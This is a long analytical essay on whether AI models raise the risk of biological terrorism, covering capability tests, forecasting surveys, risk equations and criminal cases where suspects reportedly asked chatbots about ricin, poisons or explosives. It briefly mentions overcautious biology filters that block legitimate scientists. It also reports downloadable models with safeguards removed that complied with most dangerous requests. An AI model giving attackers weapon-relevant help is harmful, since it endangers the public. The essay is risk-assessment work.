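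Others think the barrier is already weakening. Richard Moulange, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, points to AI-designed bacteriophages that outperformed the best ones previously known. Bergen cites similar work from Stanford, where scientists used AI to design 16 new viruses and then made them. These results show that AI designs don't exist only on paper, but skilled scientists did the laboratory work, so they don't show that a beginner could do the same.

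The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position between the two camps. It describes exercises in which language models gave no detailed weapons instructions but did offer planning guidance. It concludes that the added risk may not be transformative, but that AI could make tacit knowledge less of a barrier as laboratories become more automated and standardised.

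As the sceptics say, a weapon requires many steps, but help with only some of them may still be dangerous. Suppose a project has ten stages and a group has an even chance of getting through each one. Its chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. A tool that made one stage certain would double that to about 0.2%. A tool that raised the chance at every stage from 50% to 60% would raise the total to about 0.6%, roughly six times the original. This calculation treats the stages as independent, which real ones are not, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that fitting them together is a major difficulty. Still, a little help at every stage can matter more than a lot of help at one, and most tests examine only a few stages.

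Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that people treat each new technology as if it took the danger from zero to 100. She does not rule out that AI could contribute to a weapon, but she wants analysts to ask whether it helps by half a percent, by 10% or not at all. She accepts that 10% would be a lot.

### Why most attackers choose simpler weapons

Even a terrorist who could make a biological weapon might choose a simpler attack. Bergen compares Ivins with Omar Mateen, who shot 49 people dead at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Mateen had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as Ivins. On New Year's Day 2025, another attacker killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving a truck into them.

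Terrorists who tried to use more exotic weapons have usually achieved little. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point could tax a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons were mostly crude chlorine devices, along with some weak mustard gas. Several militants have tried to make ricin, a plant toxin, but nobody used it in the three cases Bergen describes, from Britain, Germany and India. In the Indian case, at least, the police arrested the man first, so his failure is not good evidence that he lacked the skill.

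Researchers who study terrorism therefore expect AI to change it gradually. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, finds that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but reports limited evidence that they significantly improve operational capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July, predicts that extremists will use commercial tools opportunistically, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results, and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most likely uses.

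Some terrorists already use AI for more than propaganda. Bergen cites a study by the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, who spoke to 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. The group had used AI to help plan attacks and design explosives, and instructors from the Islamic State had come to teach its fighters how to use it. None of this involved biological weapons, which fits the argument from motive, since the group used AI to make a weapon it already knew. But the study also shows that terrorists will learn to use AI when they think it will help.

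States have other reasons to hold back. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, lists disgust at the use of disease, the international treaty against biological weapons, and the risk that an outbreak would reach the attacker's own side. Even the Soviet Union, which had a huge biological weapons programme, never used those weapons in an operation. However, the article adds that the taboo offers less protection than it used to.

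The argument from motive works well for typical attackers, but it doesn't cover everyone. Carus found at least two groups, Aum and an American group called R.I.S.E., that wanted to kill very large numbers of people for its own sake or to remake society. R.I.S.E. planned to wipe out most of the human race so that it could start again, which it couldn't have done with a gun or a truck. Carus concluded that such people existed but lacked the ability to carry out their plans. A model might give them that ability.

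Terrorists prefer simple weapons such as guns partly because they are reliable and easier to get than the alternatives. If AI made biological weapons much easier to produce, that past preference would be a weaker guide to what terrorists would do. The argument from motive therefore depends partly on the argument about skill, and both would be much weaker if tacit knowledge stopped being a barrier.

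### Earlier alarms

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the belief that biological weapons are easy to make back to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s. Since then, people have made the same prediction about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, saying each would let untrained people do an expert's work. She thinks the belief survives partly because the American programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, leaving few people with the experience to contradict it.

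Experience alone is not always enough. She once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said that of course they could. Then she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he decided in the end that it was not so simple.

It is hard to say whether some of the old warnings were right. In April 1998, American officials reportedly told a Senate committee that an attack with weapons of mass destruction was highly likely within ten years. The anthrax letters followed in 2001, but the FBI blamed a government scientist, not a terrorist group. In early 2001, Carus thought it increasingly likely that some group would become able to cause massive casualties with biological agents. Bergen's history of the 25 years since then includes no biological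 attack that caused massive casualties.

Bergen's main example of an alarm that led to disaster is the Iraq War. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, senior American officials became preoccupied with terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The comparison with AI is loose, because the mistake was about what weapons one government had, not how easily terrorists could make them, but it does show how much harm exaggerating a threat can do.

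Bergen nevertheless does not dismiss the present warnings. He thinks terrorists, who are often well educated, will probably be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not, though he acknowledges that making an entirely new virus is still highly complex and requires special laboratories. He also recounts how senior Bush administration officials, more worried about states such as Iraq, wrongly ignored the CIA's repeated warnings in the months before September 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. Carus draws a similar lesson from Aum, which American intelligence overlooked completely despite its open hostility to the United States.

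Exaggerating the danger can do harm even when it doesn't lead to war. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that imagined AI weapons are drawing attention away from existing threats, such as Russia's use of the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. They accept that the concerns about AI "may be valid", but want a proper threat assessment before these concerns displace others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that people who believe biological weapons are easy to make are more likely to fall for Russian stories about secret American weapons laboratories.

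News coverage makes the danger seem more immediate. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines such as Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". They observe that such headlines give the impression that anyone who wants to cause harm can now obtain sophisticated weapons.

Some sceptics also suspect that AI companies benefit from the alarm. A company that warns that its model could help make a weapon is also advertising how capable the model is. If governments respond with strict rules, large companies can afford to comply more easily than small competitors can. To Bergen, by contrast, the present warnings seem less like "politicized hype" because they come from the leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. But those leaders have their own interests, so their alarm is weaker evidence than he suggests.

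A commercial motive would not make the warnings false, and companies also have reasons to play the danger down. Strong safeguards cost money and drive away customers, as Anthropic's biology filters do when they block legitimate scientists. Guessing at motives can't settle the question, and Arnold and Mauroni suggest that companies serious about reducing the risk should help pay for better data. The University of Maryland has a database of attempts by non-state groups to use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the American government stopped funding it in 2024. The team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

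## The case that a capability test cannot measure risk

Most of the argument so far has been about how much a model would help an attacker. Some researchers think that answering this question would still leave the risk unknown, because even a perfect test of a model measures only one of the things that determine how often attacks happen and how many people they kill.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that saying with confidence whether AI raises the risk requires both a sound theory of how a model could lead to harm and a robust way of testing that theory. The paper reviews the research on language models and biological design tools and finds it young, often speculative, or limited in its methods and openness. This objection applies both to a company with an alarming test score and to a sceptic who points out that few terrorists want biological weapons, because each addresses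 only one factor in the risk.

### Attempts and successes

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A capability test can show, at best, how a model changes that chance.

In an invented example, a flawless trial finds that a new model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The table shows what this would mean under three assumptions about how many people attempt an attack.

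| Attempts a year (invented) | Expected successes a year without the model | Expected successes a year with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 10, rising to 30 because of the model | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With ten attempts a year, the model raises the rate of successful attacks from one a century to about one every 33 years. With one attempt a decade, it raises the rate from one every 10,000 years to about one every 3,300. If the model also persuades more people to try, there is a successful attack about every 11 years. The trial would have produced the same finding in all three cases, although the highest resulting attack rate is 300 times the lowest.

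Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a longer version of this equation that includes the harm done by each successful attack. They apply it to biology and to computer crime, where analysts can check and correct their estimates against records of breaches and losses. They find that none of the three terms can be observed in biology. The number of sophisticated attempts is close to zero, nobody has seen one succeed from beginning to end, and the number of deaths is hypothetical.

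### What the tests leave out

Intent is the most obvious thing that capability tests leave out. In the large Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an agent, a target and a character to play, with a life history and a path to radicalisation. This is a sensible way to compare plans, but it assumes that every participant is a would-be attacker. The study therefore cannot show how many would-be attackers exist, or whether a chatbot would create more.

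Capability tests also provide little evidence of how long people would persist. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of the people who put a month into a bioterrorism project, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. He based this on the planning times of past plots and a survey of forecasters. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, though he admits these are not much like terrorism. If he is right, a model that helps only people who would have kept going for a year helps very few. But a model that helps someone fix a failing experiment might also keep them from giving up, and a two-day planning exercise would not detect that.

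An attacker has to get materials while avoiding the police. Some trials try to account for this. The specialists who graded the Amazon plans, for example, estimated the chance that security forces would stop each stage. But they were guessing from written plans, and the trial did not test whether a supplier or police officer would notice an attacker.

Capability tests also leave out safeguards and the way a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues account for both with a multiplier, set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The multiplier is lower if only vetted customers have access, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, since users can then copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The multipliers in their computer-crime calculation are assumptions, and the researchers say a real audit would need measurements, such as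 how often people get past the safeguards.

A new, well-guarded model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download, because an attacker whom the company turns away can use that one instead. The new model would still score just as high on capability tests. OpenAI's "High" threshold does not account for this, because it is defined relative to the tools available in 2021. That fixed baseline makes it easier to compare one model with the next, but each year it becomes a worse measure of what a release adds to the resources an attacker already has.

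Finally, the harm depends on what happens after an attack. If an engineered virus began to spread widely, Righetti thinks it would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The toll would depend partly on how quickly doctors recognised the outbreak and health authorities contained it, which no test of a chatbot can measure.

### How much of the path the tests cover

A capability test measures only part of an attacker's chance of success. Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biological tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

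Models had already matched or outperformed human experts on most of the public question sets, but it was hard to say what this meant. In one widely used set, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative, because its questions cover practical problems whose answers are hard to find online.

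The tests barely addressed manual skill and access to a working laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in its document on Claude Opus 4, which the review quotes, saying it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

Ho and Berg nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but the tests covered enough of the work to make the danger plausible. They also suspected that some sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill. Their review supports precaution but gives no basis for quantifying the risk.

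A year later, Anterola and colleagues found that the tests were still uneven. Most deal with planning and with designing or modifying an agent. There are no agreed AI tests for the later stages, turning the agent into a usable weapon and delivering it, although failure there would also stop an attack.

The chances of success at each stage multiply, so a model's effect on risk depends on which stage it improves. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, a model that makes planning certain to succeed raises the overall chance of success by a quarter at most. A model that raises the chance of getting through a later stage from 1% to 10% makes overall success ten times as likely. A modest improvement at a stage that nobody tests may therefore increase risk much more than an ability that earns a very high score on a planning test.

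The multiplication can also understate the danger. At some stages an attacker has several options and needs only one to work. If three independent options each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. An analyst who gives the whole stage a 10% chance will underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

### Turning test results into probabilities

Since nobody can observe the missing factors, some researchers have asked experts to estimate their combined effect. The largest survey of this kind, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who have done well in forecasting tournaments.

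The institute asked experts how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI, in a test in early 2026, would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' figures implied that the risk for 2028 was already five times their estimate.

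A later survey gives a reason to doubt these figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the same institute questioned 77 forecasters some time after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the virology test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups had different members, and some people in the second may not have known about o3, but if experts thought that such a score made an epidemic five times as likely, the second estimate should have been higher. Forecasters who were asked to imagine an AI system beating virologists may also have imagined a world that is more dangerous in other ways, and raised their estimates for that reason.

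The second survey also asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found 25% of beginners with AI completing a set of laboratory tasks, against 5% of those without it. Their median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If they had treated the whole risk as dependent on beginners' skill, the estimate would have risen fivefold, to 1.5%. A simple calculation suggests that they treated about a third of the risk as dependent on that skill. This would make sense, because their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents and did not exclude states or experts.

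All these forecasts call for caution, because the forecasters were very wrong about a real eight-week trial of this kind and may be at least as wrong about an event that has never happened. Before the trial reported its results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with AI to complete the tasks. Only about 5% did, and the beginners with AI did no better than those without it. Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters about the epidemic again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

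The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference that is close to the spread in the invented example. The estimates were closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some of them may just have moved towards the group.

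In the first survey, experts' median estimate of the risk rose to 1.25% when they supposed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that governments would require leading models to stay closed and to resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and that companies selling synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The AI was equally capable in both scenarios, but the estimated risk was about three times as high without the protections.

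#### Building the estimate from its parts

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, estimated each factor separately and multiplied the estimates. He considered only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He started with the number of people who have the education and money to try, then estimated how many could make a virus, how many of those would overcome practical obstacles such as detection, and how many would want to try in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that an outbreak would spread and the number of people it would kill.

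He then asked what would follow if AI passed two tests. To pass the first, it would have to enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. To pass the second, it would have to help them write attack plans that a panel of experts considered satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such a project would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

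The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this model, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes the newcomers are less likely to attempt an attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. He also assumes that the newcomers' willingness to try would double, so part of the increase in risk comes from a greater willingness to attack, which neither test would measure.

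Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% without the new AI abilities and 0.6% with them, fairly close to Righetti's. But his uncertainty is so large that his 90% ranges overlap. They run from 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the new abilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them, so a risk of 1% a year would be consistent with either.

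Better tests would remove only some of this uncertainty. Righetti rates the evidence as weak for three of his factors: success in the laboratory, willingness to attack, and the chance that an outbreak would spread. A large laboratory trial could improve the estimate of laboratory success. AI companies' tests do not measure willingness to attack, though he suggests that national security agencies may have private data on it.

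### An attempt at a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues wanted to use the risk equation to set thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. In biology, they found the wording of Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's equivalent already similar, but could not turn it into a number.

To test models on computer attacks, the researchers could use a simulated company network in which a model has to complete 32 steps. The test is pass or fail, and the first models to pass appeared in 2026. For biology, they could not find a test that was hard enough for current models, had outside validation and covered the whole path to an attack. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

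They therefore described what a future threshold would require. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and how uncertain they are. A simulation would combine these estimates across many scenarios. A model might cross the threshold if an attacker's overall chance of success at least doubled in a tenth of the scenarios. The improvement would have to come mainly from the stages that now stop attackers, since models already do very well at the others.

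This would be a better test than the present ones, but it would still measure ability. The proposed threshold depends only on the chance of success, and the researchers give no figures for attempts or deaths in biology. The test would also miss some serious attacks because they designed it for mass-casualty attacks, whereas California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage.

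### Whether a partial measure is good enough

Defenders of capability tests can reply that a developer could tell the risk was rising without knowing how large it was to begin with. If the number of attempts and the harm per attack stay the same, tripling the chance of success triples the risk, whatever those numbers are. The first two rows of the invented example differ a hundredfold in risk, but in both the model makes an attack three times as likely.

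The reply works if the missing factors change more slowly than the models do, which is probably true for some of them. The number of people with biology doctorates does not change sharply from one year to the next, whereas AI passed the virology test about five years before most forecasters expected.

Other factors can change as quickly as the models. When Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks in August 2026, the public could get much more help with biology from the model, although its ability had not changed. A law on DNA screening or the release of a powerful downloadable model could change the risk just as abruptly. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to weaken some of the physical barriers, and they call the reassurance those barriers now provide a "time-limited assumption".

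AI may also change some of the missing factors. If people are more willing to try once they think they can succeed, attempts will rise along with ability. In the third row of the example, the trial shows a threefold increase in the chance of success, while the risk grows ninefold. With stronger safeguards, the test would instead overstate the increase in risk, because it would still show a threefold increase after the company had blocked most of the help.

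Even when the reply holds, a company that knows the risk has tripled still doesn't know how much it should give up to reduce it. With ten attempts a year, tripling the chance of success adds one expected successful attack every 50 years. With one attempt a decade, it adds one every 5,000 years. This difference matters to a developer deciding how many legitimate biologists to turn away, but not to one deciding which of two models needs stronger filters, because it affects both models equally.

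## What the lack of a known attack does and does not show

The record of real attacks and plots is the best evidence of how many people try to make biological weapons, which tests of a model cannot measure. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a biological attack in which AI gave material help, though in a few criminal cases a suspect had allegedly asked a chatbot about a toxin.

### Suspects who asked about toxins

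The clearest case is in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which also made public David Relman's conversation with a chatbot. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of trying to make ricin for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search for advice.

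The article dates the arrest to August, but the details match those of Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, whom Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped in his car on 7 November 2025. According to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, he had turned his home and restaurant in Hyderabad into a laboratory but had not finished making the poison. Investigators did not yet know how pure it was, but one official thought the process "seemed to be perfect". They also did not know how he meant to use it, though two alleged accomplices had scouted locations in three cities.

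The chatbot seems to have played a minor part. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a digest of Indian press reports, says that Saiyed used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources, but got detailed instructions for preparing the toxin from his handler abroad. The digest is a weak source on its own, because Indago's software drafted it and staff edited only the formatting. But The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot* also reports that the handler sent instructions, over Telegram, and does not mention AI.

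India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026. Its statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, describes foreign handlers and a secret home laboratory but does not mention a chatbot. Investigators were still analysing digital evidence at the time, so more details may emerge. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested the allegations.

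OpenAI told the Times that, based on public reports, the doctor, Saiyed, had sought information that was already online. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because no public source reproduces the answers he received. In 2020, before today's chatbots existed, a woman in Quebec made ricin at home and mailed it to President Trump and eight Texas officials, according to The BayNet's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty To Mailing Ricin To President Trump In 2020*. Saiyed had a medical degree and a handler who told him what to do. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but no public evidence suggests that he would have made less progress without it.

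Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old man in June 2026 after OpenAI reportedly alerted the FBI to his ChatGPT conversations. According to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT*, he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking schools, churches and police officers, and looked for information about poisons, including ricin. Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances at his home. His lawyer says the conversations were not serious. A court released him in August under electronic monitoring, and prosecutors had not charged him. OpenAI gave the police his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so investigators could not tell what information the model had supplied.

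In a lawsuit against OpenAI over an alleged poisoning, a man claims that his wife asked ChatGPT about oleander, a poisonous garden plant, and that it helped her plan to kill him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that screenshots in the complaint appear to show the chatbot discussing fatal amounts and how a poisoner might hide the plant. The husband himself says she had told the chatbot she was afraid he would poison her. Prosecutors in North Carolina charged her with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. If the claims are true, the model gave more help than it is known to have given in Gujarat. But poisoning one person with a garden plant requires none of the skills that would-be makers of biological weapons have lacked.

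Lists of AI incidents can make such cases look more conclusive than they are. The OECD's monitor of harm involving AI classes the Times article as an "incident", the category for actual harm, in its entry *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*. The entry's explanation, which an AI system wrote, gives the Indian arrest as one reason. But nobody had reported any injuries from the ricin, and the conversations in the rest of the article were mostly experts' tests.

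### Chatbots before shootings and bombings

There are many more recorded cases of chatbot use before conventional attacks. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has found at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots supported the planning. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with technology companies, counted 30 cases with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The New Republic cites a count by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) of at least five lone attackers, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland.

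Three days after Saiyed's arrest, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least 11 people. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) describes a 7,500-page charge sheet in which investigators allege that the group's "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT to research explosives. Police found no link between the bombing and the ricin case. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that the main suspect in the May 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic had also researched explosives with a chatbot, as had a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel that January.

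These cases show that violent people consult chatbots, but they rarely show that the chatbots made a difference. The engineer in the Delhi case also used YouTube. After a student shot two people dead at Florida State University in April 2025, the state's attorney general said that ChatGPT had given the shooter "significant advice". CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence* reports OpenAI's reply that the answers contained information from public sources. OpenAI made the same argument about the doctor in Gujarat. Tech Against Terrorism counts 70 deaths in attacks where someone used AI, but nobody knows how many of those people would be alive if the attackers had had only a search engine.

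The comparison still helps the sceptics in one respect. It is now hard to believe that biological cases are scarce because terrorists have not yet taken up AI, or because police never look at suspects' chats. Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram and found that the group used AI in every stage of its military activity, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Some of them said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich writes in a passage in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* that its use of AI "remains conventional". ADF Magazine reports that neither Boko Haram nor its Islamic State offshoot has obtained chemical or biological weapons. This fits the Combating Terrorism Center article's finding that terrorists have historically favoured cheap and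 reliable technology.

Safeguards may account for part of the difference. Developers have built their strictest filters for biology and chemistry, while Tech Against Terrorism found that about a third of the answers in its tests of 27 models would help a terrorist. A person planning a bombing may therefore get more help than a person planning to release a pathogen. But the tests included two downloadable models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests. Someone determined to ask about biology could have used one of those models.

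### What zero attacks can rule out

If AI-assisted biological attacks happen at random and independently, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Statisticians usually treat a rate as reasonably consistent with four years of no attacks if it gives that result at least 5% of the time. At the highest such rate, 4*r* is about 3, so *r* is about 3/4 of an attack a year.

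A four-year record with no known attack doesn't rule out, at the usual 95% level, an average of three attacks every four years, a rate most people would find terrifying. It counts strongly against much higher rates. At two attacks a year, the chance of four years without one would be about 0.03%.

Someone might begin by thinking that a low rate of 0.01 attacks a year (one a century) and a worrying rate of 0.2 a year (one every five years) are equally likely. Four years without an attack had a 96% chance at the low rate and a 45% chance at the high rate. That record should lower their probability for the high rate from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.96), or about 32%.

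That calculation gives the models of 2023 the same weight as those of 2026, although few people thought early chatbots could help much with a weapon. It would be fairer to start in May 2025, when Anthropic first said it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. The calculation also assumes the public would learn of every AI-assisted attack. The table shows how the result changes when either assumption changes.

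| Evidence | Chance of no known attack at 0.01 a year | Chance of no known attack at 0.2 a year | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, every attack recognised | 96% | 45% | 32% |
| Four years, half of attacks recognised | 98% | 67% | 41% |
| 18 months, every attack recognised | 99% | 74% | 43% |
| 18 months, half of attacks recognised | 99% | 86% | 46% |

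In the last row, the evidence barely changes the person's estimate. Even under the most favourable assumptions, the final estimate depends mostly on the initial one. Someone who initially gave the higher rate a 10% chance would now give it about 5%, and someone who initially gave it 90% would now give it about 81%. Starting from even odds, it would take more than 15 years without an attack for the probability of the higher rate to fall to 5%.

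The record is even weaker evidence about the catastrophes that worry AI companies most. The Forecasting Research Institute has two estimates of the chance of a major human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5% a year. If someone considered the two equally likely to be correct, four years without such an epidemic should lower their confidence in the higher one only from 50% to 49%.

The record is better evidence about small attacks than about large ones, because small attacks are less rare. The New York Times reports "a few dozen" biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small. If that means 36, there have been about 0.64 a year. If AI had doubled that rate at the end of 2022, we would expect two or three extra attacks by now, and the chance of seeing none of them would be about 8%. If the public recognised only half of such attacks as AI-assisted, that chance would be about 28%. This is moderate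 evidence that chatbots have not yet caused a wave of small attacks.

A low rate of attacks could also have several explanations. Perhaps almost nobody wants to carry out such an attack, models are of little use to those who do, or safeguards have stopped them. Any of these could result in zero attacks, but if safeguards are the reason, it would be a mistake to loosen them because nothing has happened.

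### Delay and changing models

The calculations so far assume a constant rate, but if AI makes attacks easier, the rate should rise as models improve. Suppose it doubled every year and reached 0.2 in the fourth year. The expected number of attacks over the four years would be 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.375, and there would be a 69% chance of seeing none. The rate for the fifth year would be 0.4, so anyone who used four years without an attack to predict the fifth would badly underestimate the danger.

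Attacks also take time to prepare. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need months to make a biological weapon, and the doctor in Gujarat had not finished when the police caught him. If a typical project took a year, someone who had the newer models from the start could have attacked only in the last six of the 18 months since May 2025. Six months without an attack would lower a starting probability of 50% only to 48%.

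The public also has to find out what happened, which can take months. Indian investigators filed their charge sheet in the Red Fort case about six months after the bombing. Florida's attorney general announced his investigation of ChatGPT's role in the university shooting a year after it happened. People noticed both attacks at once, and the suspects were known. The Rajneeshees' salmonella attack was harder to recognize, and investigators took a year to solve it. If an AI-assisted poisoning in early 2026 took as long to solve, it might still look like an ordinary outbreak.

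### How an AI-assisted attack could go unrecognised

An attack enters the record as AI-assisted only if someone realises that it was an attack, identifies the attacker, finds the conversations with the model, and shows that the model's help mattered. If each of these four steps succeeded 84% of the time, the public would learn of only about half of such attacks, so the assumption in the table is not especially pessimistic.

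Once there is a suspect, that person's conversations with AI are often easy to find. *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes police using them in murder and arson cases. It quotes a cybersecurity expert who says suspects ask very direct questions because they expect their chats to stay private. Careful groups are harder to follow. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, says in NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* that they switch between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, so no company sees the whole plan. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) points out that this early research is hard for anyone else to observe when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

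Showing that the help mattered is the hardest step, and it may be impossible even with a complete record. Investigators would have to work out what the attacker would have done without the model. In an uplift trial, a control group shows what people can do without the model, but a criminal case has no such comparison. The police in Brazil didn't even have the chatbot's replies. A trial in the Gujarat case may also leave the question open, because a court can convict someone of plotting to use ricin without deciding whether ChatGPT helped.

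Some cases stay secret and never reach this point. Intelligence agencies may keep a foiled plot secret to protect a source. Companies decide for themselves which users to report, because no US federal law requires them to report questions about weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI reported the man in Brazil but not the suspicious biology users whom the Wall Street Journal described in July. It also decided not to tell the police about a person whose chats its automated system had flagged. That person later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that left nine people dead.

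The record could also overstate AI's role. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so many criminals will have asked one something relevant to their crimes, just as they will have used a search engine. Reporters have an incentive to put ChatGPT in the headline. An attack in which AI made no difference could easily enter the record as the first AI-assisted biological attack, and that one mistake would raise the count from zero to one.

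### What the shortage of plots adds

Sceptics can accept all this and reply that plots are evidence too. Most plots fail or end in arrest, so there should be many more plots than attacks. If AI were drawing people towards biological weapons, the police should be catching some of them, but so far they have caught very few.

This is a good argument, and a calculation shows how much difference it could make. Suppose that for every AI-assisted attack, ten AI-assisted plots come to light. An attack rate of 0.2 a year would then imply two known plots a year, and a rate of 0.01 would imply one a decade. The table again starts from even odds and uses the number of plots known after four years.

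| Known AI-assisted plots in four years | Probability of the higher rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 80% |

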